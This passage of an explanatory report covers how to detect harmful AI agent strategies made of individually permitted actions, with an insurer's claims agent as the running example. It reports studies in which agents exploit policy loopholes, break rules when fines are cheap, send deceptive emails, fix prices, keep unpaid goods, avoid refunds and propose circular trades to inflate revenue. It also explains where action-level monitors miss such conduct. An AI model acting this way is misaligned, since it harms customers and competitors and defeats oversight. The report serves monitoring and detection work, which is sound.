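Training might also have taught the model to produce plans that the simulator scores highly instead of exploiting the rules. When shown 441 pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher, the model was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. This suggests that it had not learned to target the simulator, but the test is not conclusive, because training can fit a model's plans to a simulator's quirks without enabling the model to predict the scores.

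A more serious limitation is that the model only wrote plans. It did not book flights, deal with an airline's responses, or sustain a strategy over hundreds of actions. A language model rated the historical plans at about 2.8 out of 4 for feasibility, which is some evidence that a person could carry them out. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage.

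The trained model was also small by current standards. After the same training, four other open models with about 4 to 26 billion parameters each matched 46% to 52% of the historical amendments. The effect therefore occurs in more than one model, but these tests can't show whether it grows or shrinks in the much larger models that companies use as agents.

### Open violations

SocioHack gives no reward for breaking a constraint. When breaking a rule carries little penalty, agents often break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing agent, told to keep costs down and buy toner from one of five suppliers. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The prompt mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000, in wording that ranged from a command to use certified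 suppliers to a statement that doing so was not mandatory.

Across these wordings and several levels of fine, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. The agents broke rules less readily than the lower figures suggest, because one version of the prompt expressly allowed the cheaper choice. When the regulation was phrased as a command and the prompt mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time.

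Information about fines could reduce compliance. With the same command, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equaled the price difference between the two suppliers, so breaking the rule would save money on average unless an audit was certain. When the prompt described a large and likely fine, compliance returned to 100%.

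These are failures of single actions, and checking the supplier's certificate would have stopped every prohibited purchase. The agents also rarely hid what they were doing, and mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of 6,743 noncompliant responses. The formally compliant strategies in SocioHack offer no such clue. If the insurer adds a strict check on each action but keeps a demanding payout target, it may stop the open violations and leave its agent with only compliant ways of reaching the target.

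### When the rule itself is unclear

Some strategies that look like exploitation are reasonable readings of a badly written policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the written policies in τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and found 17 points where an agent could defend more than one course of action. These ambiguities affected seven of the 50 airline tasks.

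In two of these tasks, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids that, but it allows upgrades from basic economy and changes to flights in other cabins, so an agent can upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. In two other tasks, the agent can get around the ban by cancelling the booking and making a new one. The policy allows each step but does not specify whether an agent may combine them.

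The test accepts only one answer, so an agent that reads the policy differently appears to make an error. Three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and 51% of attempts at the others, but seven tasks are too few for that gap to be strong evidence. However, the maintainers of a later version, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks, and in two of them they gave opposite answers to the upgrade question. A monitor can't infer from a policy's text whether a combination is allowed if the policy's own maintainers can't agree on it.

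The retail tasks also had unclear rules, but these caused no failures. Once an agent had modified an order, the software changed the order's status and refused further changes. A similar block would suit the insurer for any combination of steps that is always unwanted, but second requests are sometimes acceptable.

### Simulated businesses

Business simulations come closer to real campaigns because the agents carry out their decisions over months of simulated time. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and can email the others. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs with 13 models. The researchers found no instruction about deception or collusion in the prompts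 they could search.

They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims and about 21% concerned collusion. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The agent's reasoning was available for 131 of them, and the main judge found none in which the agent had explicitly formed an intention to mislead.

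Every email in that count has a fault of its own, so an action check with access to the business records could in principle catch it. Li and colleagues left out unilateral pricing because a seller that raises or matches a price on its own is competing normally. Their figure therefore doesn't cover sellers who keep prices high without discussing them.

Andon Labs, the AI safety testing company that runs the simulation, has described both kinds of behaviour. Сизов (2026) recounts in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that, in a 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 and then charged $2.14. The proposal was itself a violation, but the $2.14 price broke only an agreement that the sellers should never have made.

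Claude Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. This is a closer example of a strategy made of permitted actions, because both the refusal and the price matching would pass a check on single actions. Li and colleagues' rules would even count the refusal as pro-competitive, and only their separate audit of the agent's reasoning might have caught the plan.

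Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language-model sellers colluded tacitly while seeing only each other's prices. No single price in such an experiment breaks a rule. They also cite a 2026 study by Keppo and co-authors, which found that this kind of collusion weakens when the agents differ from one another, as they usually would in a real market.

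Avoiding refunds is the nearest equivalent to the insurer's obstruction. After a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and noted that this had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena runs. A seller can have a good reason to refuse any one refund, so the total is more revealing than a single refusal, but to interpret it we would need to know how many refunds the customers were owed.

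This behaviour varies widely between models. In another set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Some of these results were arguably prompted, since the single-player version of the test tells models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

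The clearest example of harm from a combination of permitted actions comes from *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), a simulated coffee market in which six agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. In one experiment, both roasters had a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed circular trades, in which the two rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. If each sells the other coffee for $1,000, both report $1,000 more revenue although neither has gained anything.

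The marketplace allows any firm to trade with any other, so each sale complies with its rules, but together the sales mislead anyone who judges the firms by revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal for circular trading, while other models often accepted. A check on messages might have caught the proposals, because GPT-6 Astra made them openly. A monitor that saw only the sales would have to match trades in both directions to recognise the scheme. Sugiura and colleagues built a simple version of this into their end-of-period accounts. When they estimate market prices to value leftover stock, they ignore trades between firms that also traded in the opposite direction, which removes most of the profit from circular trading.

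*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) uses an automated system to build games that tempt players to misbehave. Players are told to win but also to respect stated norms. Five models attempted to exploit a loophole or an unenforced rule in 30.3% of episodes, and some of these attempts broke a stated rule that the software failed to enforce. Because the games were designed to provoke exploitation, this figure can't be read as a rate for ordinary work.

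### What has happened outside simulations

Real deployments have produced much less evidence. The hackers who split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude chose that strategy themselves, so the case shows only that agents can carry out such a campaign. Chatbots' manipulative replies to real users are closer to the insurer's pressure tactics, though a single reply can be manipulative by itself.

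Agents have run real shops, but only small ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and was told to make a profit. Anthropic reported that it came close to success and failed in curious ways. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by agents, with more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000. It lists deception and scamming customers among the behaviours the company looks for. In deployments this small, staff can investigate individual complaints, but a moderate difference in how an agent treats two groups of customers would be hard to distinguish from chance.

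There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of a deployed agent devising a compliant but harmful campaign against the people it deals with. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because such a campaign would be hard to notice. For example, if an agent sends second requests to some customers more often than to others, each letter may be correct, so no customer has a faulty one to complain about. Outsiders seldom have the records needed to compare the rates.

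## How is pressure measured across many contacts?

One claim file contains all the evidence of pressure on a claimant, so the difficulty is choosing what to count. Ten settlement offers in ten weeks seems like a low rate of contact, at one a week, but the file looks much worse if we count the nine offers made just after the claimant had turned one down.

Researchers and regulators have developed several such counts, mostly for websites, debt collectors and chatbots, not for agents that handle cases. The table applies them to the storm-damaged roof claim, with a few invented details.

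| Measure | In the roof claim | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per week | One | Slow campaigns that last for months |
| Channels used | One (letters) | Contacts that another department makes |
| Prompts after a refusal | Nine | People who stay silent instead of refusing |
| Steps to refuse against steps to accept | A letter and a contractor's estimate, against a one-word reply | How hard each step is |
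| Share who reverse their choice later | Unknown for months | People who regret the choice but can't undo it |

None of these counts proves coercion by itself, since a claimant may want to hear from the insurer every week. Experiments can measure the effect of extra prompts on what people agree to.

### What extra prompts do to people

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered a made-up identity-protection plan to about 2,000 American adults in an online survey. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the "accept" button included the word "recommended", and people who wanted to decline had to click through another screen and give a reason. In the aggressive version, people who declined also had to sit through several more screens about identity theft, with a countdown before they could move on.

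The acceptance rates below come from slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator.

| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The two figures for the aggressive version imply that about one person in eight quit. Leaving is a way of refusing, so dropping these people from the count makes the pressure look more effective than it was.

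The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's competition authority have said that dark patterns can have a stronger effect in combination than alone, according to an article quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Pattern Research from Lior Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri*. The experiment fits that view but doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the aggressive version had both more screens and harsher ones. In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked particularly well.

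The aggressive version also provoked a backlash, while the mild version more than doubled acceptance without one. An operator who relies on complaints to detect pressure would therefore tend to find aggressive campaigns and miss mild ones. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version, so they may also bear more of the harm.

### Following the whole journey

A reviewer who judges a website one screen at a time can miss patterns that span several screens, just as a check on individual actions can miss a harmful strategy. Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2025), in *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"*, propose a method for analyzing the user's whole journey. An analyst first labels the dark patterns on each page, using a standard list, and notes which buttons or words produce them. The analyst then lays the pages out in order and marks which patterns occur together and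 how long each one lasts. Finally, the analyst examines the service as a whole, including how people joined it.

An analyst can see some patterns only by viewing the pages in order. One type on the list is "adding steps", and the analyst can't tell from a single page whether that step was unnecessary. They also have to know what the user was trying to do and how many pages the task needed.

Gray and colleagues demonstrated the method on the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes faster delivery and video streaming. Amazon's internal name for the process was Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In a lawsuit against the company, the FTC (2023) traced the shortest route on a desktop computer from Amazon's home page:

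1. Prime Central
2. Manage Membership
3. End Membership
4. Continue to Cancel
5. Continue to Cancel
6. End Now

On a phone, the shortest route to cancelling took eight clicks. Joining took one or two, as Courthouse News reported from the complaint, and a person cancelling met 15 options over four pages. Several of these, such as "Keep My Benefits" and "Remind Me Later", exited the cancellation process, and anyone who chose one by mistake had to start again. Of the five buttons on the last page, only "End Now" ended the membership immediately.

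It is common for a company to remind a departing customer of what the service offers, and every page in the route had a button that led onwards. The cost builds up along the sequence. If a share $r_i$ of the people who reach step $i$ go on to the next, the share who finish all $n$ steps is

$$C = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n.$$

Suppose 90% of people continue at each step of a cancellation process. If the process had one step, 90% would cancel, but if it had six, only 53% would. Someone who studied any one of the six screens would see 90% of the people who reached it continue. These figures are invented, and a real process would probably lose more people at some steps than at others.

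The FTC sued under a 2010 law that requires online sellers of subscriptions to provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 the judge ruled that the law applied to Prime. The evidence on whether the cancellation process was "simple" conflicted, so he left that question for trial, Courthouse News reported. Later that month, before the trial reached a verdict, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, according to WTTW News' *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*. The case shows that a regulator can base a claim on a sequence of steps, but it did not establish how many steps are too many.

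Some of the settlement's terms cover single screens. For example, Amazon may no longer label the button for declining Prime "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and an action check could enforce that. The cancellation terms cover the whole process, which must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming and must use the same method as signing up. The refunds also depend on sequences of actions. People who tried to cancel but kept Prime can claim if they used no more than ten benefits in a year, and Amazon has to find the failed attempts in its own records, according to Retail Insight Network. Low use is a sensible test because it helps to separate people who gave up on cancelling from people who changed their minds and went back to using the service.

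In *Deception by Design*, Purohit, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Gray's method to a self-ordering kiosk at a McDonald's in Germany. They went through 12 screens as a hurried customer who always taps the first prominent option. Between the order overview and payment, the kiosk showed a page of recommended extras, another offer and a request for a donation, and then returned to the home page. Each refusal took another tap, and the running total rose as the order grew from a burger to a meal to a meal with extras.

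The kiosk study has no data on what real customers did. Purohit and colleagues cite industry reports that kiosks raise the average McDonald's order by 11% to 30%, but some of that increase could come from customers having more time to browse. In Gray's study, experts judged from screenshots that the patterns amplify one another, but nobody measured the effect on subscribers. Gray and colleagues also doubt that their method suits sweeps of many services, because it takes so much reconstruction.

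An AI agent's sequence would be easier to reconstruct in one way, because the operator already has a log of every message. But an agent may write a different sequence for each person, while a website shows much the same pages to everyone, so an analyst would have to compare thousands of paths instead of mapping a single flow. One way to compare them would be to count how many messages it took each claimant to refuse an offer for good.

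### A legal limit on contacts

In debt collection, regulators have turned repeated contact into a number. The limit is in the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, part of a set of rules called Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator.) The law presumes that a collector's calls to one person about one debt are acceptable if the collector:

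- makes no more than seven calls within any seven consecutive days, and
- does not call within seven days after a conversation about the debt.

A collector who exceeds either limit is presumed to have broken the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) excludes some calls from the count, such as those that fail to connect and those the person agreed to within the past week.

A program could check both limits by counting calls and comparing dates, but the official commentary lists facts that can overturn either presumption. Seven calls in a week may be harassment if six of them came on one day, or if the person had already refused to pay. A collector may also have a good reason to call again soon after a conversation, for example to warn that a late fee will be due the next day. A monitor that enforced only the numerical limits would allow some harassment and block some useful calls.

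Texts and emails do not count towards the limit of seven calls. They fall under a broader ban on any conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, and the commentary states that individually lawful acts may break this ban when considered together. In its example, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several unsolicited emails. The calls are within the limit and the emails would be acceptable by themselves, but the CFPB considers it likely that the cumulative effect is harassment.

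Suppose that an AI agent collects debts under these rules. It calls one person once a day, and the person never answers or replies.

| Week | Calls | Texts | Emails | All contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 28 |

Any seven consecutive days contain exactly seven calls, so a monitor that counts only calls reports the same acceptable figure all month. Always stopping exactly at the limit is itself suspicious. Meanwhile, the total number of contacts has grown three and a half times, although the person being contacted did nothing to invite this. To detect the growth, a monitor has to add up contacts across all channels. Whoever sets it up has to decide what total is too high, because the commentary gives no number.

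The call limit also leaves a gap because it applies to each debt. A person with three debts could receive 21 calls in a week without any account exceeding the limit. A monitor should count calls per person, which requires linking the accounts that belong to the same person.

Within a year of Regulation F taking effect, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reported that many consumer advocates had noticed more emails and texts from collectors. The advocates thought most collectors were keeping to the call limits, but the NCLC (2022) noted that this is hard to assess, partly because the limits are per account. The report relies on advocates' impressions rather than counts. Collectors may also have sent more emails and texts for reasons other than evading the call limits, since the rule clarified how they may use both.

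### One reply or a whole relationship

Tests of manipulation by AI systems mostly measure single replies. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts, some written by people and some by language models. The prompts fall into six categories, one of which covers attempts to keep the user talking. Another model judged each conversation for the dark pattern its prompt targeted. The results are useful for comparing models. But because the prompts are designed to bring out bad behaviour, the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, and an operator can't add them up to learn what one user experiences in a year.

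Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, are a closer parallel to the insurer's creeping offers because many of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app.

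In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The tactics included complaining that the user was leaving too soon and hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellness and produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 participants sent a goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. On average, those who got a neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the neutral reply did.

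Curiosity and anger explained these results, but enjoyment did not, even though more time in an app is often taken as a sign that people like it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

Many of the tactics are faults in a single message. For example, a good action check could block a companion that pretends to grab the user's arm. The line about one more thing is harder to object to because friends often say it, and it was the most effective tactic in the experiment. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read a short exchange that ended with either one of the five tactics or a neutral farewell. People who read the line about one more thing rated it as more manipulative than people who read the neutral farewell rated that,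 but they were no more inclined to give up the app. As with the mild dark patterns, complaints and cancellations would be a poor way to detect this tactic.

Neither the audit nor the experiments measure pressure over a long relationship. The audit covers one reply after a brief chat on a new account or in a fresh conversation, and the experiments measure the effect of one reply over the next ten minutes. The closest test of a longer relationship compared 5-minute chats with 15-minute ones and found no difference in the effect. If the audited rate of 31% held, someone who said goodbye to Replika every evening would receive about 113 manipulative replies in a year. The rate might differ for long-standing users, and the effect of each appeal might grow or fade with repetition.

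An operator would have to follow each user for months to measure the relationship. It could record how often the companion resists a goodbye, how long the user then stays, and how many times the user has to repeat the goodbye. The insurer could similarly record how often its agent returns to an offer that a claimant has rejected.

### Separating pressure from persuasion

If people who receive more contacts accept more often, none of these counts shows why. The contacts may have worn people down, they may have reminded busy people of something they wanted anyway, or the agent may have written more often to people who already seemed likely to accept. An operator can rule out the last explanation by contacting a randomly chosen group less often. Any later difference in acceptance between that group and the others, beyond what chance would produce, must then come from the contacts.

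Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) ran a field experiment on cookie notices, the boxes in which websites ask for permission to collect data. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the notices they saw. People accepted all cookies more than half of the time even without any dark pattern, so a high acceptance rate was not evidence of manipulation. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects.

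A comparison group shows how many acceptances the contacts caused. To tell whether those acceptances came from pressure, the operator also needs to know what people thought of their choice after the contacts stopped. People who were persuaded should usually still be content with it a few months later, while people who were worn down are more likely to want to reverse it.

Suppose the insurer's agent offers claimants a quick cash settlement, which they can cancel within six months. It writes weekly to one randomly chosen group of 1,000 claimants and monthly to another group of the same size. The table shows two possible results for the weekly group.

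| Out of 1,000 claimants | Monthly contact | Weekly contact, persuasion | Weekly contact, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Later cancelled | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| Kept the settlement | 450 | 540 | 480 |

Weekly contact produces 100 more acceptances in both cases, so we can't tell persuasion from pressure by the acceptance rate. In the persuasion case, 90 of the additional settlements last, compared with only 30 in the pressure case, where the weekly group also has 70 more cancellations than the monthly group. Some people would have cancelled anyway, so nobody can identify the 70 claimants whom the extra letters wore down, but the comparison shows roughly how large the effect is.

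The insurer should divide by all 1,000 claimants in each group. If it compared only those who accepted, the two sets of people would no longer be random, because the weekly letters affected who accepted in one group. Strahilevitz's adjusted figures avoid the same error by keeping people who quit the survey in the total.

Cancellations understate regret when a decision is hard to reverse, and a signed insurance settlement usually closes the claim. The insurer could instead compare what each group received with an independent estimate of the repairs. The claimant with the damaged roof accepted $12,800 for $20,000 of work, or 64%. If claimants who received weekly offers averaged 64% and those who received only two offers averaged 80%, the repeated offers would be costing people 16% of their repair bills.

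The insurer would also have to read the messages sent to the comparison group. An agent with a demanding payout target and only two offers to make might write them far more forcefully, and the gap between the groups would then understate the pressure on both.

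## How is discrimination measured when every decision has a valid reason?

Analysts measure this kind of discrimination by comparing how often different groups receive the same treatment. They then check whether the gap is large and whether chance or a legitimate difference between the groups could explain it. They developed the main tests for employers, lenders and courts, not for AI agents.

Discrimination can be measured by statistically analyzing decisions together, even when each one has a valid reason. When New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, the card's issuing bank could explain every decision that customers had complained about, citing factors such as credit score and income. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, report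 that the investigators also statistically analyzed the lending policy as a whole and found no unlawful discrimination.

The 15-point gap in the insurer's second requests would fail almost any test, so a narrower gap better shows how the tests differ. Suppose the agent sends second requests on 20% of 8,000 claims from group A and 26% of 2,000 claims from group B.

### The size of the gap and the role of chance

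The adverse impact ratio divides the less favoured group's rate of a good outcome by the more favoured group's rate. Here the good outcome is avoiding a second request, which 80% of group A and 74% of group B manage:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{0.74}{0.80} = 0.925.$$

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the two rates differ substantially. The agent passes easily. The EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Chien and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have given it more weight than the law does.

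The rule is lenient when a burden falls on few people. If an insurer accused 1% of group A and 10% of group B of fraud, 99% and 90% would escape accusation, and the ratio of 0.91 would pass. Comparing the accusation rates instead shows that group B is ten times as likely to be accused. In the document example, comparing the rates of second requests shows that group B is 30% more likely to get one.

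The two-proportion z-test asks whether luck could explain the gap. Even if the agent treated both groups alike, their rates would differ slightly from year to year. The test divides the observed gap by the typical size of such chance differences, called the standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_B - p_A}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the number of claims from each group, and $p$ is the combined rate. The agent sent 2,120 second requests on 10,000 claims, so $p$ is 0.212 and the standard error is about 0.0102. The gap of 0.06 gives a $z$ of about 5.9. An agent that treated everyone alike would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million years of claims.

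The US Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in a Texas county. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the population but only 39% of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. The Court wrote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that selection was random, and this difference was about 29 standard deviations. Analysts commonly set the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations because chance alone produces a larger difference only 5% of the time.

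The two tests can disagree in either direction. The table adds a much smaller insurer, which handles 80 claims from group A and 20 from group B.

| | Large insurer | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A avoids a second request | 80% of 8,000 | 80% of 80 |
| Group B avoids a second request | 74% of 2,000 | 60% of 20 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.925 | 0.75 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
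| $z$ | 5.9 | 1.9 |

The ratio measures the size of the gap, and $z$ measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance, but neither shows why it exists. The small insurer's gap is more than three times as wide as the large insurer's, but it would disappear if four more of the 20 claimants in group B had avoided a request. The large insurer's narrower gap is almost certainly real.

With enough claims, even a gap too small to matter produces a high $z$. If an insurer had ten million claims split in the same proportions, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would give a $z$ above 6. According to Chien and colleagues, courts therefore generally want evidence that a gap is both large enough to matter and unlikely to be chance. An operator that repeats the test every week also needs a stricter threshold, or it will get frequent false alarms.

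Some outcomes are amounts, not yes-or-no events. For these, analysts can use the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A}{s}.$$

If group A waits 40 days for payment on average, group B waits 46, and the standard deviation is 30 days, then $d$ is 0.2. Like the ratio, $d$ measures size and doesn't grow just because the insurer handles more claims. It can hide harm concentrated on a few people, since an average wait of 46 days could mean that most of group B waited 40 days and a few waited several months.

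### Which differences are legitimate?

The insurer could reply that group B's claims needed more documents. Analysts test such explanations by regression, which estimates the gap between people who are alike in other recorded ways. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common form is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_i + \beta_2 x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that claim $i$ gets a second request, $B_i$ is 1 if the claimant belongs to group B and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is a control, such as the kind of damage. If $\beta_1$ is zero, the control accounts for the whole gap.

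The dispute is over which controls to include. Suppose the insurer divides its claims into simple and complex ones.

| | Group A: claims | Group A: second requests | Group B: claims | Group B: second requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6,000 | 900 (15%) | 900 | 135 (15%) |
| Complex | 2,000 | 700 (35%) | 1,100 | 385 (35%) |
| All | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 2,000 | 520 (26%) |

The agent treats both groups identically within each kind of claim, so $\beta_1$ is zero. Group B receives more requests only because more of its claims are complex. If complex claims need more paperwork, an analyst who did not control for complexity would wrongly conclude that the agent was biased.

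The regression still gives zero if we replace "complex" with "flagged by the fraud-screening software" and leave every number unchanged. But the software may be the source of the discrimination, as the plaintiffs in the State Farm case allege of that company's software. If so, an analyst who controls for the flag would hide the bias by controlling for its cause.

No statistical test can distinguish these two situations, because the data are the same, so an analyst has to find out where each control comes from. Controlling for facts that were fixed before the insurer handled the claim, such as the age of the roof, is usually safer than controlling for labels that its software or agent created. Adding the controls one at a time also helps. If the gap falls from six points to zero when the fraud flag is added, the flag needs investigating.

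Facts from outside the company can be contentious too. Chien and colleagues describe a case against SafeRent, which scores rental applicants. The plaintiffs objected to its use of credit history, which tends to be poorer among Black and Hispanic applicants, and argued that the score was a bad guide for people whose housing vouchers guaranteed payment to the landlord. The case ended in 2024 with a $2.28 million settlement and changes to the scoring.

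The choice of comparison group can decide a case. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), 15 of the 405 teachers that a Missouri district had hired over two years were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the teachers in the district's recruiting area if that area included the city of St. Louis, and 5.7% if it didn't. The shortfall in Black hires was more than six standard deviations using the first figure and less than two using the second. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide which comparison was right.

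*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company's loan prices, shows how much measured discrimination depends on what the analyst holds constant. Among borrowers with the same true riskiness, Black borrowers received more favourable interest rates than other groups, while women received less favourable rates than men. The audit covers only loan prices, so it would miss a lender that turned minority applicants away at random and then priced its loans fairly. An insurer that studied only completed settlements would similarly miss claimants who had given up.

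### Matched files and better alternatives

In a matched-pair review, people compare individual files that ought to have received the same treatment. Bank examiners use a version of this method for loan applications. The insurer could do it as follows:

1. Take the claims from group B that received a second request.
2. For each one, look for a claim from group A with similar damage, value and paperwork that did not receive one.
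3. Read both files and ask for an explanation of the difference.
4. Repeat the search with the groups reversed, and compare the number of mismatches in each direction.

The fourth step matters because any agent whose decisions are partly random will produce mismatches. If only the group B claimant received a request in 100 pairs, and only the group A claimant did in 95, the reviewer has found inconsistency but little sign of discrimination.

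Reading the files can reveal things nobody thought to record in a database. For example, the agent might have sent one claimant a friendly message asking for a photograph, but the other a formal letter asking for a contractor's estimate. However, close matches are scarce, so this kind of review usually covers far fewer claims than a regression.

If a gap remains, the insurer can ask whether another policy would work as well and produce a smaller gap. Under US civil rights law, a company can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve similar aims. Chien and colleagues point out that this question arises in the State Farm complaint about claims processing. A 2026 change to US credit rules affects how this test applies to lenders.

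The insurer might find that many second requests happen because the first letter was vague. For a random sample of claims, it could try a letter that lists every document the claim is likely to need. If second requests fell to 12% for group A and 14% for group B, and the insurer made no more mistaken payments than before, the new letter would be better for everyone.

Such alternatives are probably common in software. Many models can be about equally accurate and still differ in how they treat groups, which is known as the Rashomon effect. But Chien and colleagues find that investigators lack an efficient way to search for the fairer ones.

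### When nobody has recorded race

All these tests require the analyst to know who belongs to which group, and many companies don't have that information. Allstate, which in 2007 settled a case over allegedly discriminatory insurance premiums, held no information on its policyholders' race. US law generally forbids lenders outside the mortgage market from collecting this information.

Investigators often estimate it by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For surname $s$ and area $g$, the probability that a person belongs to racial group $r$ is

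$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(g \mid k)}.$$

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The claimant lives in an area that is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the claimant is Black is then $(0.4 \times 3)/(0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1)$, or 67%.

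An analyst can use the 67% as a weight, or label everyone above some threshold as Black. If 900 claimants had this estimate, a 50% threshold would label them all as Black, although about 300 would be white. The formula also assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group. Surnames generally separate Black from white Americans less well than they identify Hispanic or Asian Americans, so estimates for Black and white Americans depend heavily on the address.

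These errors can shrink or exaggerate a gap. Suppose that, in the insurer's example, the method misclassifies 500 members of each group as belonging to the other. If the agent responds to claimants' actual group, these errors reduce the measured gap from 6 points to about 4.

If the agent responds to neighbourhood, the measured gap can instead be too large. Suppose the method assigns people to groups by neighbourhood, and the agent sends second requests on 20% of claims from one neighbourhood and 28% from the other. The measured gap is 8 points, but the true gap between the groups is 5.5, because some members of group A live in the neighbourhood that gets more requests. An analyst should therefore check whether the agent has access to addresses before trusting a gap estimated from them.

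### Audits of language models

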